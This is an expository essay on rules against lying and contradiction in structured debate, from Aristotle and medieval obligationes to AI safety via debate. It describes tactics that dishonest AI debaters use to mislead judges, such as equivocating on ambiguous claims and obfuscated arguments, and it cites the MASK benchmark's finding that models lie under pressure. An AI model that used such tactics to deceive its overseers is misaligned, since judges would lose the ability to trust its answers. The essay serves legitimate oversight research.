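# Rules Against Lying and Inconsistency in Structured Adversarial Dialogue

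## The participants, the judge, and the difference between a lie, an error and a contradiction

An adversarial dialogue is an exchange under fixed rules in which two sides defend opposed claims, usually before a judge. Contested trials and university disputations are examples. The rules set who speaks when, what counts as an answer and how the exchange ends. They also set what happens when a speaker contradicts himself, concedes a point, or turns out to have said something false. Anyone who drafts or assesses such rules needs to ask which of them help the side with the true answer to win, and whether strict penalties for falsehood, which apply whatever the speaker believed, punish people for honest mistakes.

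Thinkers in many places have worked on such rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Argument and Argumentation* traces reflection on argument through ancient Greek, classical Indian, classical Chinese, medieval Latin and medieval Islamicate philosophy. In Plato's dialogues, from the fourth century BC, Socrates asks yes-or-no questions until his partner has to admit the opposite of what he first claimed. Indian manuals from the first centuries AD list points of defeat, the faults that make a debater lose the contest. European logicians of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries wrote treatises on obligationes, exercises in which a respondent accepts a starting proposition, normally a false one, and must then answer without contradicting it. Islamic scholars standardised their own theory of disputation around 1300. In 1970 and 1971 the philosopher Charles Hamblin published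 formal dialogue games, which are explicit rules for who may say what and when. He cited the obligationes as his inspiration (Uckelman 2012). Perjury law punishes false testimony, and in 1970 the US Congress extended it to witnesses who contradict themselves under oath. Since the early 1980s, economists have modelled what an informed speaker will tell a less informed listener when their interests differ. AI debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge, dates from 2018.

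### The speakers, the judge and the designer

The simplest form of the dialogue has a question, two speakers with different answers, a sequence of turns, and a judge who knows less than the speakers. A judge who could check every claim alone would not need them. The judge may lack facts, like a juror who was not at the scene, or may lack the skill to assess the arguments. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates from late 2019 over physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. The judges could read the whole argument and still have trouble telling which physics was right.

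The person who writes the rules is also a participant, though often an absent one. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, distinguish this designer from the judge and list what the designer controls: the question and the permitted answers, the language, the permitted moves, the stopping point, the choice of which fact the judge checks at the end, and the rewards. The designer does not control what is true or which checks are available to the judge. A program can enforce some rules, such as a ban on repeating the same string of words, but only a judge can stop a speaker from rephrasing an old point. A ban on falsehood depends even more on the judge, because it can be enforced only when someone can show that a statement is false.

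### AI debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed AI debate as a way for people to supervise systems whose work they cannot check directly. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one side gains the other loses. Researchers also use "debate" for groups of models that discuss a problem and take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes that method from debate before a judge.

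The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, an opponent can usually expose a lie, and both debaters do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and his co-authors treated this as an empirical matter that might hold in some settings and fail in others. Their debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. In most later experiments, researchers instead assign one debater the false answer to see whether that debater loses.

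Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska, and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. They continue until neither expects another statement to change the judge's mind. If Alice had instead answered "Bali" by switching to Hawaii, she would have lost under the proposed rules, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska and she had abandoned her answer. Irving and colleagues grant that this is unnatural among people, who learn from each other as they talk, but defend it for fully trained debaters, who already use the best arguments available. The defence is weaker for any person or machine that can still overlook something.

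An informal game that the researchers played among themselves illustrates why lying should be harder than telling the truth. Two players saw a photograph of a cat, and the judge did not. The honest player said that a certain spot was the cat's green eye. The liar, who had to maintain that the animal was a dog, called the spot a blade of grass, and the honest player answered that grass would also show green above and below it. Each lie needed another to support it, and the supporting lies had to fit facts that both players could see. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language account of the proposal, adds that the players usually had to limit how fast the judge could ask for information, to give the liar a fair chance.

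The 2018 work also included a small machine experiment. The judge, a program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, identified the digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. Two debaters who saw the whole image then chose the six pixels between them, one arguing for the true digit and the other trying to mislead. The honest side won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name a false digit in advance and stick to it, but 74.4% when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. Requiring the liar to commit to one digit therefore raised the honest side's win rate by 14.5 percentage points. Because the debaters could not fake pixels, the experiment measured resistance to misleading selection and provides little evidence about false statements.

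Research since then has qualified the central claim. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a major obstacle, the obfuscated argument, which is a dishonest argument that one debater can produce easily but the other cannot refute with reasonable effort. The paper offers a new protocol with guarantees for questions that are stable enough. Experiments with real judges have had mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose unfamiliar scientific topics and had about half of the judges start from a false general belief. Reading a debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, though readers were still wrong about two times in five. Talking with a single AI advocate barely changed accuracy. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%,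 a drop that could be due to chance.

### Lies, errors, contradictions and exposed falsehoods

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, with the intention that the person believe it. A true statement can therefore be a lie if the speaker believes it is false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he thinks the man is elsewhere. The comrade has in fact moved to the cemetery, and the guards catch him there. The prisoner still lied, because he believed his statement was false. An honest error is a false statement that the speaker believed when he made it.

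Philosophers disagree about whether lying requires an intention to deceive. *Lying and Deception* reports that several no longer think so, and Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, finds that the only requirement all reasonable definitions share is an insincere statement. Requiring the intention is still useful for adversarial dialogue. A respondent in a medieval obligatio who grants "You are in Rome" while standing in Oxford knows the statement is false, as does everyone present. He doesn't intend anyone to believe it, and it would be odd to call him a liar. A debater whom an experimenter assigns to defend the wrong answer, however, does want the judge to believe him.

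A speaker can also deceive without lying, and a rule against false statements does not cover this kind of deception. In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week. She replies, truthfully, that he has been ill for two weeks, but leaves out that she went on a date with him the night before. Barnes and colleagues often saw the same tactic in their physics debates, where the dishonest side would break a problem down in the wrong way and then make claims that were each true.

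A contradiction occurs when one speaker commits to two statements that cannot both be true. At least one of them is false, but the contradiction alone does not show which, or whether the speaker knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes* distinguishes a duty of honesty, to stick to the truth as far as one knows it, from a duty of coherence, to avoid denying what one has already accepted. A speaker can break either duty while keeping the other. An exposed falsehood is a statement that the opponent or the judge has shown to be false during the exchange. Whether a falsehood is exposed depends on what evidence the other side has.

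An invented dispute over whether the island ferry sailed on Monday evening illustrates all of these. The ferry did sail, at half past five. Ruth says it sailed. Karl, who was on board and wants to hide the fact, says it did not.

Ruth tells the judge that she stood on the quay and watched the boat leave at six. She believes this but has the time wrong, so it is an honest error. Karl says that the boat lay in harbour all night and that the crew went home early. Both statements are lies, and they are consistent with each other. He adds that the main pump had failed. He is making this up, but the pump really had failed and the crew had sailed on the spare, so this lie is true. Then he asks Ruth when she got home. She says she got home at a quarter past six, after a 45-minute walk. She has now contradicted herself without lying, because nobody can watch a boat leave at six and finish that walk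 fifteen minutes later. Last, Karl produces a notice showing that the harbour closed to all traffic at a quarter to six, which makes Ruth's error an exposed falsehood.

The judge has now seen a contradiction and an exposed falsehood from Ruth and neither from Karl. If the rules award the contest to the speaker with the cleaner record, Karl wins.

To tell an error from a lie, a judge needs some idea of what the speaker believes. The judge has to guess a human speaker's beliefs from motive and conduct. For AI speakers, researchers must first define belief. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a work on detecting statements that a model believes to be false, concedes that it is difficult to say in general whether a model believes something. Under one of its working tests, a model counts as believing a statement if it could not have done well on its training material without absorbing it. *Confidently Deceptive*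 (2026) classifies a mistaken answer as an ordinary error unless there is separate evidence of an attempt to mislead.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for lying more directly. The researchers put a model under pressure to say something false, for instance by asking it to write a press statement for a client with something to hide. Separately, they asked it about the same fact three times in neutral terms and added two indirect questions where the answer was yes or no. They treated a stable neutral answer as the model's belief. If the statement under pressure differed from the belief, they recorded a lie, and if the belief differed from the facts, they recorded an inaccuracy. Across 27 models from early 2025 or before, those trained with more computing power were much more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but, if anything, less honest (−0.60). The method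 requires questioning the same speaker afresh with nothing at stake, which no court can do. When the researchers labelled 150 cases by hand, they agreed with the automated verdict 86.4% of the time, so a penalty for lying that relied on such verdicts would rest on an error in roughly one case in seven.

### Truth-tracking and fairness to the speaker

Rules are truth-tracking when defending the true answer makes a side more likely to win. The natural measure is the probability that the side defending the true answer wins, which would be one half if the judge tossed a coin. Barnes and colleagues aimed for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate.

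The words "because its answer is true" exclude a cheap way to score well. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a judge who believes whatever an AI system tells him. Current systems left to choose mostly pick the right answer, so this judge would usually be right, yet a system that lied to him would do just as well. They therefore measure how much better a speaker fares with the true answer than with the false one:

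score difference = log(probability the judge gives the true answer when a speaker argues for it) − log(probability he gives the false answer when a speaker argues for that).

With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. For the credulous judge, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero. When two equally able debaters speak simultaneously on opposite sides, this measure is equivalent to the judge's accuracy. Kovařík and Carey apply a stricter standard, calling a debate truth-promoting only if the true answer wins whenever both sides play as well as possible. That standard suits a proof, but it doesn't cover debates in which speakers make mistakes.

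A rule can help the true side win more often and still be unfair to a speaker by penalizing him when he said only what he believed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true side is always honest, the false side always lies, and a judge left to himself picks the true side 60% of the time. Under a new rule, a speaker loses if he is the only one with an exposed falsehood, and otherwise the judge decides as before. Suppose also that liars are exposed in half of all debates and honest speakers, through error, in a tenth, independently of each other. The rule then decides half of all debates. The true side wins 45% of all debates this way (0.5 × 0.9), and in the other 5% (0.5 × 0.1) an honest speaker loses because of a mistake. The judge decides the remaining half and picks the true side in 60% of them, which raises the true side's total from 60% to 75%.

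With other numbers the rule fails on both counts. If the subject is so intricate that honest speakers slip up in 40% of debates, while careful liars are caught in only 20%, the true side wins about 46% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. The rule helps the true side only when the percentage of liars among the speakers it defeats is higher than the percentage of debates the judge would get right without it. A rule that penalised speakers only on proof of intent would never wrong an honest speaker, but where such proof is rare, the judge's accuracy would stay close to the original 60%.

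American perjury law is meant to secure some of both. Congress wrote section 1623 of the federal criminal code to make testimony more reliable, according to the Congressional Research Service (2014). When a witness has made two sworn statements that cannot be reconciled, the Department of Justice tells prosecutors that they need not prove which one was false. But under the statute, as published by the Government Publishing Office, a witness who believed each statement when making it has a defence, which Ruth could use.

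Irving and colleagues leaned towards the stricter side. They suggested telling judges to punish misleading behaviour that the opponent reveals, even if the debate then fails to answer the original question. They also noted that a debater held to everything it said earlier has a motive to defend "a lie or unintentional misstatement", and they sketched a variant in which a new agent takes over at each step and has no earlier mistakes to defend. An honest speaker has the same motive as a liar. If Ruth will lose for admitting that the boat did not leave at six, she has a reason to insist that it did, and the judge may never hear that it left at half past five.

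## Recording what each speaker is committed to

Before a judge can rule that Ruth has contradicted herself about the ferry, the rules must establish what she is committed to. A transcript doesn't show which of her statements she still stands by or what else they commit her to. In 1970, Hamblin addressed this by keeping a running list for each speaker, called a commitment store, and specifying what each type of move adds to the list or removes from it.

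Walton (2011), in *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System*, describes the game that Hamblin built to show how this works. Two players, White and Black, take turns. A player who asserts a statement adds it to his store of commitments. A player who says "no commitment" to a statement removes it from his store or, if it was never there, makes clear he does not hold it. Players may also ask whether a statement is true, ask why the other side holds it, or demand that a player committed to both a statement and its negation say where he stands. Hamblin wanted that demand because he was modelling Socratic discussion, in which a questioner leads his partner into inconsistency. His stores can therefore contain contradictions.

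A speaker can be committed to a claim without believing it. Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, gives the example of an accused man who defends his innocence in court while knowing that he is guilty. A commitment is often good evidence of belief, but for Hamblin it depends on what a person says and does in the dialogue, which Walton contrasts with treating commitment as a state of mind. This makes a rule against contradictory commitments much easier to apply than a rule against lying, because a judge can inspect a speaker's commitment store but cannot observe the speaker's beliefs.

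### Six moves and their effects

Prakken reviewed the main formal systems for persuasion dialogue, in which each side tries to convince the other of its view, and found six common moves. In the table below, p is a statement, S is a set of statements offered as reasons, and C is the speaker's store before the move.

| Move | What the speaker does | The speaker's store afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| claim p | asserts p | C ∪ {p} |
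| why p | challenges p and asks for reasons | C |
| concede p | admits p | C ∪ {p} |
| retract p | withdraws p, or declares that he does not hold it | C − {p} |
| p since S | gives S as reasons for p | at least C ∪ S |
| question p | asks for the other side's opinion on p | C |

Prakken states no effect for a question, but a speaker who only asks for an opinion has nothing to add to his store. The words "at least" are there because systems differ over what giving reasons adds to the store. Some also add the conclusion p, which matters when a speaker uses an argument to attack something the other side has said. Others add the link "if S, then p".

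The ferry dispute can be played out with these moves, using the version in which an argument also commits its speaker to the conclusion.

| Turn | Move | Ruth's store | Karl's store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ruth claims that the ferry sailed | sailed | (empty) |
| 2 | Karl asks why | sailed | (empty) |
| 3 | Ruth argues that it sailed, since it left at six | sailed; left at six | (empty) |
| 4 | Karl argues that it did not leave at six, since the harbour closed at 5.45 | sailed; left at six | harbour closed at 5.45; did not leave at six |
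| 5 | Ruth concedes that the harbour closed at 5.45 | sailed; left at six; harbour closed at 5.45 | harbour closed at 5.45; did not leave at six |
| 6 | Karl questions whether the ferry left at six | sailed; left at six; harbour closed at 5.45 | harbour closed at 5.45; did not leave at six |
| 7 | Ruth retracts "left at six" | sailed; harbour closed at 5.45 | harbour closed at 5.45; did not leave at six |
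| 8 | Karl claims that the ferry did not sail | sailed; harbour closed at 5.45 | harbour closed at 5.45; did not leave at six; did not sail |

After turn 5 Ruth holds two statements that cannot both be true, assuming that no boat leaves a closed harbour. Some systems would forbid the concession, while others let the conflict stand until her opponent demands that she resolve it. By turn 8 everything in her store is true, and Karl's store holds two true statements and a lie, but the stores alone do not show which statements are true. Ruth's mistake is no longer in her store, though it remains in the transcript. Anyone who penalizes false statements must therefore decide whether to count only what a speaker holds at the end or everything the speaker ever held.

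### Silence, consequences and concealed commitments

In this example Karl's store stays empty while only Ruth is making claims, but it would not in a game that Mackenzie published in 1979. Prakken explains that Mackenzie wanted silence to imply consent, so a claim enters both the speaker's store and the hearer's, and stays in the hearer's until the hearer challenges it. Ruth's opening claim would commit Karl to the ferry having sailed, and his "why" at turn 2 would release him. At turn 3 he would become committed to "left at six" and to the link from leaving at six to having sailed. Arguing for the opposite at turn 4 would not count as a challenge, so he would then be committed to both the statement and its denial.

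A rule that counts unchallenged statements as conceded saves time, because nobody has to confirm what neither side disputes, but a speaker who overlooks a statement can later contradict a commitment they didn't know they had. Walton and Krabbe, in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), designed a game that takes more work but avoids this problem by requiring each player to concede or challenge every premise of the other's argument in the next turn.

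The next choice is how far a speaker's commitments extend beyond his words. Hamblin counted a speaker as committed to whatever clearly follows from what he has said or accepted. Walter Burley, who wrote a treatise on obligationes around 1302, was stricter. According to Uckelman's *Obligationes as Formal Dialogue Systems*, Burley required the respondent to grant everything that follows from the starting proposition together with his earlier correct answers.

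The strict version is too demanding for ordinary debate. Anyone who accepted the axioms of arithmetic would be committed to theorems that nobody has thought of yet. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so after turn 5 Ruth would be committed to everything, including the claim that the ferry never sailed.

Mackenzie therefore counted only immediate consequences as commitments. A player committed to p, "if p then q" and "if q then r" is also committed to q, but not to r. In Walton and Krabbe's game, a player whose commitments imply something the opponent has asserted must either concede it or withdraw one of the commitments that imply it. This rule suits an honest speaker better, because he can withdraw a concession once he sees what his concessions imply.

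Arguments also rest on premises that nobody states. In *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, Krabbe (1999) imagines Peter arguing that the fine skating weather will last because John says the almanac predicts it. The argument works only if John is right about the almanac and the almanac is right about the weather. If Peter's commitment store held only what he said, he could disown either premise as soon as his opponent Olga attacked it. Mackenzie, and Walton and Krabbe, prevent this by treating anyone who gives a reason for a conclusion as also committed to the link between the two.

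Walton and Krabbe also divide each store into assertions and concessions. A speaker must defend an assertion if challenged. A mere concession only allows the other side to use the statement in its own argument. If Peter asks Olga to agree that the almanac is right and she does, he cannot then ask her why she thinks so, because she may have accepted it on trust. Without this division, a speaker who accepted an opponent's point to move the discussion along would have to prove it, and so would have good reason never to concede anything.

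So far, every commitment has come from something said in the dialogue. Walton and Krabbe call these light-side commitments and contrast them with dark-side commitments, which others can only infer from a speaker's background or behaviour, including what he has said elsewhere. The speaker may not know that he has them. In one of Krabbe's examples, Olga doubts that the almanac proves anything about the weather. Peter answers that she has always said she trusted it completely and that her whole position implies as much, and she admits it. Krabbe suggests that a commitment revealed this way could then be fixed for the rest of the dialogue.

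The idea appeals to anyone who wants a debate to reach what people really think, but the example works because Olga is, in Krabbe's words, "an honest discussant". A dishonest one would deny ever having trusted the almanac, and the judge would have to investigate her past. Prakken adds that if the permitted moves depend on concealed commitments, the public record is no longer enough to show whether a player has followed the rules. He leaves such commitments out of his own worked example because they are hard to model on a computer. In a contest before a judge, it seems safer to admit a speaker's outside statements as evidence he can dispute than to enter them in his commitment store.

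### Escaping the record through ambiguity

All these systems assume that everyone can tell which statement a speaker has made. This is easy when the statements are logical formulas, but in ordinary language someone has to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a debating platform, built on Prakken's rules, that uses a language model to decide this. Comparing sentences is little help against a speaker who chooses an ambiguous one and waits to see which meaning he needs.

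In 2019, Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI at first planned for debaters to alternate free statements of up to 350 characters. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend to misunderstand it or complain that it was badly put, and the judge lost track of which points had been answered. In a debate about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked what would happen if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater asked what that meant and added a question of his own. Even clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate did not decide reliably.

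The team then adopted a stricter format, in which the debaters picked one disputed claim each round and argued only about that claim in the next, until the dispute was small enough for the judge to settle. This exposed the ambiguity more clearly. A short claim taken out of context can mean several things, and debaters had 250 characters to explain concepts the judge had never encountered.

In this trick, the dishonest debater tries to establish Y by asserting X and then asserting that X implies Y. X has one meaning that is true but does not imply Y, and another that implies Y but is false. If the opponent attacks X, the debater adopts the true meaning, and if the opponent attacks the step from X to Y, the debater adopts the false one.

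In the iceberg debates, one side argued that when air escapes from a bubble in the ice, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice and the air inside it, whose displacement does not change, or only the remaining ice, whose displacement does increase. That side could switch between these meanings, using the first when the opponent denied that water would spill and the second when the opponent denied that the displacement increased.

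The honest side could try to explain the switch, but this did not work reliably because the explanation was long and the judge was already confused. The judge also could not simply rule against anyone who spoke ambiguously, because, as Barnes and colleagues concede, the honest debater "will inevitably say ambiguous things too".

### Questioning earlier copies of a debater

A speaker can shift his meaning only because he knows how his opponent is attacking. The team therefore put the question to a version of the debater that did not know. This is possible with AI debaters because a program can be copied as it was at an earlier moment.

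1. A debater makes a claim, and the system can recreate that debater as it was immediately afterwards.
2. Later, the opponent picks the claim and writes a question about it, of at most 200 characters.
3. A copy of the debater from that earlier moment answers, also in at most 200 characters. It has seen nothing that happened since.
4. The opponent may put the question to several fresh copies, perhaps ten, which cannot communicate with one another.
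5. The opponent chooses one answer and shows it to the judge, with the question, in place of an argument.

The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the exchange that the opponent chooses to show.

For example, there are four prime numbers up to 10: 2, 3, 5 and 7. The dishonest debater says there are five, because there are three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the second count is right, but he has counted 5 twice, so the total does not follow. If it excludes 5, the total would follow, but the second count should be one. A copy of the dishonest debater who is asked early what "between" means has to choose without knowing which half of the argument the opponent will attack. If the copies all give the same answer, the honest debater attacks the half that answer makes false. If their answers differ, the honest debater can show the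 judge one that conflicts with what the dishonest debater now says.

The same question works in the iceberg debate. If the copies say they meant only the ice, the honest debater replies that water spills only if the total displacement rises. If they say they meant the ice and the air, the honest debater replies that the air escapes instead of sinking lower. If a copy refuses to choose, the honest debater can rephrase the question and, if that fails, show the judge the evasion. The other debater can then hardly build an argument on a claim that their own copy refused to confirm or deny.

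Mixing the answers does not help the dishonest side much. If each copy chooses between two meanings by coin toss, the chance that ten copies all agree is 2 in 1,024. If each copy has a 90% chance of choosing the same meaning, the ten answers still conflict about 65% of the time.

### Why this adds theoretical power

Barnes and colleagues state that cross-examination raises debate "from PSPACE to NEXP". These are classes of problems, grouped by how much work it takes to solve or check them. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computer takes. Irving and colleagues had shown that ordinary debate between perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE. Such debate cannot settle problems outside PSPACE, because a computer could work out the winner by searching through all possible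 debates one at a time, which takes only about as much memory as one transcript.

NEXP contains the problems for which a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check, where both the proof and the checking time may be exponentially long. It includes everything in PSPACE, and computer scientists generally believe that it is larger.

The gain comes from the record. Suppose the dishonest debater gives a false final result for a computation of 2ⁿ steps, in which even one snapshot of the machine's memory is too long for the judge to read. If the judge could read exact snapshots, the honest debater would ask for the one at the midpoint. Because the result is wrong, at least one half must contain a mistake, so the honest debater would challenge that half and ask for its midpoint. With n = 30, the computation has about a billion steps, and thirty such rounds are enough to reach a single faulty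 one.

The method fails because the snapshots are too long for the debaters to describe exactly. After a couple of rounds, the descriptions of the start, middle and end are all vague. An enormous number of exact middle states may fit some reading of the start, and an enormous number may fit some reading of the end, even if none fits both. The opponent can therefore defend whichever half the honest debater challenges by choosing a middle state that fits that half.

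Cross-examination supplies the missing detail one bit at a time. The honest debater can ask a copy of its opponent, taken at the start of the game, for any single bit of any snapshot. If the copies have a definite answer for every bit, the dishonest debater is in the same position as if it had written out the whole computation in advance with a mistake somewhere in it. The honest debater, who is assumed to know what the copies would answer, can halve the computation as before until one faulty step remains. That step involves few enough bits for the judge to read. If the dishonest debater changes one of them late, questions to the early copies will very probably reveal the original value. The dishonest debater is in effect committed to an exponentially long document that nobody writes down but that the opponent can inspect at any point, and checking a document of that length is what distinguishes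 NEXP.

The result concerns players of unlimited ability, but real debaters cannot search a billion-step argument for its flaw, and the honest debater can still lose to an argument that neither side fully understands. The practical evidence is several examples in which the team found the method promising.

Barnes and colleagues also suspect that the game has no equilibrium, and so no honest equilibrium, in which neither side would gain by departing from honest play. They compare it to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, with all four players identical. Partners lose unless they make the same move, and they cannot agree on one in secret. Each player has to be predictable to his partner and unpredictable to his opponents, although all four think alike. Training AI systems on such a game could produce unstable behaviour.

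### Versions for human debaters

People cannot be copied, but a skilled cross-examiner can get part of the effect of copying by hiding the purpose of his questions. In an example from Prakken, a witness says that the suspect was at home with her that day. The prosecutor asks whether she is a student and whether the day fell in the summer holiday. He waits until she has said yes to both before asking whether all students are away in the summer.

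Barnes and colleagues propose two closer substitutes. In one, debaters work in pairs, and one partner waits outside while the other debates. If a debater suspects that an opponent has changed his meaning, the opponent's partner comes in, reads the debate only up to the disputed statement and answers the same question. The challenger's partner then sees both answers and guesses which came from the opponent's partner. A correct guess wins the debate. The researchers had not tested this version, and a reader of their writeup soon noticed that a blind guess succeeds half the time, so any side that expects to lose should challenge.

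The other substitute is backtracking. When a debater gets an unexpected answer, the debate returns to the round in question, the opponent confirms what he meant, and the debate resumes from there. This works only if both sides act in good faith, since a losing debater could keep sending the debate back.

### Honest speakers with unsettled wording

An honest debater often has no definite meaning in mind when she makes a claim, although cross-examination assumes that she does. For example, Ruth says that the ferry left at six. Asked whether she means that it cast off or that it cleared the harbour mouth, she may realise that she never thought about it. Ten copies of her might well give different answers without lying.

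If each copy gives the debater's usual answer nine times out of ten, there is the same 65% chance that at least one of ten will differ, and her opponent may show the judge that one. The chance is still 40% if each copy gives her usual answer nineteen times out of twenty, and it falls to about 10% only at 99 times out of a hundred. A differing answer is more dangerous because Barnes and colleagues tell judges to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so compelling evidence of lying or misleading loses the debate. Showing the judge all ten answers would reduce the risk but would take more of the judge's attention.

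The danger increases if any difference between answers decides the result. The discussion under the writeup includes a proposal for a simpler team game, in which a debater wins outright if the two members of the opposing team answer a yes-or-no question differently. Its proposer noticed that a debater could then ask something so obscure and irrelevant that two honest partners would probably disagree.

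Ruth differs from the debater with the primes because her argument survives once the meaning is fixed. Whether the ferry cast off at six or cleared the harbour mouth at six, it sailed. Her argument would still rest on the wrong time, but the ambiguity gives her no advantage. The primes argument fails on either reading of "between". A fairer rule would therefore make the questioner show that the argument needs both meanings at once. This would give the judge more to follow, and the honest side in the iceberg debates had trouble getting this kind of explanation across.

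Rules can also let speakers clarify their wording before anyone holds it against them. Some medieval authors, William of Ockham among them, allowed a respondent to "draw distinctions" when a proposition was ambiguous, as well as to grant, deny or doubt it. *Risk Agoras* (McBurney and Parsons, 2000) describes a system for debating whether chemicals cause cancer. It includes a move called precizating, which lets a speaker whose argument has been challenged qualify it openly and continue. A liar could use this move too, but the new version goes on the record and he has to defend it from then on. Similarly, debaters in the two-person teams may write as many notes as they like about what they mean, which the opponent can read but the judge cannot. If Ruth notes at the start that by "left" she means "cast off", her partner will find the note and give the same answer.

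## Making speakers answer and holding them to what they grant

A commitment store is of little use if the speaker never commits to anything. Karl could keep his empty by answering every question about the ferry with another question. Since antiquity, rules for disputation have addressed this by having one side ask questions, requiring the other to answer them, and holding the answerer to what he grants.

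### Aristotle's questioner and answerer

Aristotle's *Topics*, a fourth-century BC handbook on argument, describes a contest in which one person defends a thesis and another tries to refute it by asking questions. The questioner wants the answerer to admit the most extravagant consequences of the thesis, while the answerer wants any absurdity to seem the fault of the thesis and not his own. Aristotle therefore treats choosing a bad thesis and defending a thesis badly as different mistakes.

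The questions must allow a yes or a no. Aristotle says that "What is man?" is not a proper question, but the questioner may list the possible meanings of "good" and ask whether it means one of them. If the questioner gives several cases that support a generalisation and the answerer cannot produce an objection, the answerer should grant the generalisation. The questioner has to give his cases before he can demand an objection. If the answerer does not answer, the questioner should take him to task or break off, and is himself at fault if he keeps asking. An answerer who blocks the argument without offering a counterexample or a counter-argument shows what Aristotle calls ill temper.

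The answerer need not believe what he says. According to Aristotle, a learner should always state what he thinks, but a contestant only has to appear unaffected by the questions. Someone who defends another person's opinion should answer as that person would. For example, a man defending Heraclitus's view that good and evil are the same will not grant that contraries cannot belong to one thing at the same time, even if he believes it himself.

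### The rules of an obligatio

The medieval obligatio is a stricter version of this contest. Uckelman (2012) points out in *Interactive Logic in the Middle Ages* that Burley described the two players' jobs in nearly Aristotle's words. The respondent in an obligatio normally starts from a known falsehood, whereas Socrates questioned people about claims they believed.

In the most common form, the opponent puts forward a starting statement, the positum, and the respondent accepts it if it could be true. The opponent then puts forward further statements one at a time, and the respondent must grant, deny or doubt each of them. The exchange ends when the respondent contradicts himself or when the opponent calls "cedat tempus" (time's up). The two may then discuss how well the respondent answered.

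A statement is relevant if it follows from what the respondent is already bound to, or is incompatible with it. All other statements are irrelevant, however interesting they may be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Burley's treatment as six rules, which in plain words are:

1. Grant the positum whenever the opponent puts it forward.
2. Grant whatever follows from the positum.
3. Deny whatever is incompatible with the positum.
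4. Answer an irrelevant statement on its merits: grant it if you know it is true, deny it if you know it is false, and otherwise doubt it.
5. Grant whatever follows from the positum together with what you have already granted and the opposites of what you have correctly denied.
6. Deny whatever is incompatible with that same collection.

Because of the last two rules, each answer to an irrelevant statement can make other statements relevant. Read (2013) gives an example in *Obligations, Sophisms and Insolubles*. The positum is "Every man is running". The opponent says "You are running", and the respondent, who is standing still, denies it as irrelevant and false. The opponent then says "You are a man". This is true, but the respondent must deny it, because if every man is running and he is not, he cannot be a man.

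A respondent who answered "I doubt it" to everything after the positum would never contradict himself, but Uckelman notes that he would be breaking the rules, which oblige him to grant some statements and deny others. Burley also required all answers to describe the same moment. If the respondent grants that he is sitting and then stands up, he must go on granting that he is sitting. Without this rule, an opponent could catch him in a contradiction just because the facts had changed.

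### The bishop in Rome

Burley's best-known example begins with the positum "You are in Rome". The respondent is in Oxford and is not a bishop.

| Step | The opponent's statement | The answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | You are in Rome | Accepted | It is false but possible |
| 1 | You are not in Rome or you are a bishop | Granted | It is irrelevant, and true because he is not in Rome |
| 2 | You are a bishop | Granted | It follows from the positum and step 1 |

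At step 1, the positum does not settle whether "You are not in Rome or you are a bishop" is true, because a man in Rome may or may not be a bishop. The respondent therefore has to answer according to the facts. An "or" statement is true if either half is true, and he is in fact not in Rome, so he has to grant it. At step 2, he is bound by both the positum that he is in Rome and the statement he granted. The positum rules out the first half of that statement, which leaves only the second, that he is a bishop.

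An opponent can use the same trick to establish any false statement q that is compatible with a false but possible positum p. The opponent first proposes "not p or q", which is true because p is false, and then proposes q, which follows from p and "not p or q". Burley gave this as a rule of the game.

He has still not contradicted himself, and he never has to. Read sets out the reason, which he credits to the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes. Let S be the set containing the positum, everything the respondent has granted and the opposite of everything he has denied. At the start S contains only the positum, which could be true, so S is consistent. There are then three possibilities for each new statement:

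- It follows from S. The respondent grants it, which adds nothing that S did not already imply.
- It is incompatible with S. He denies it and so adds its opposite, which S already implied.
- It is irrelevant. S implies neither the statement nor its opposite, so he can add either one safely. If he doubts it, he adds nothing.

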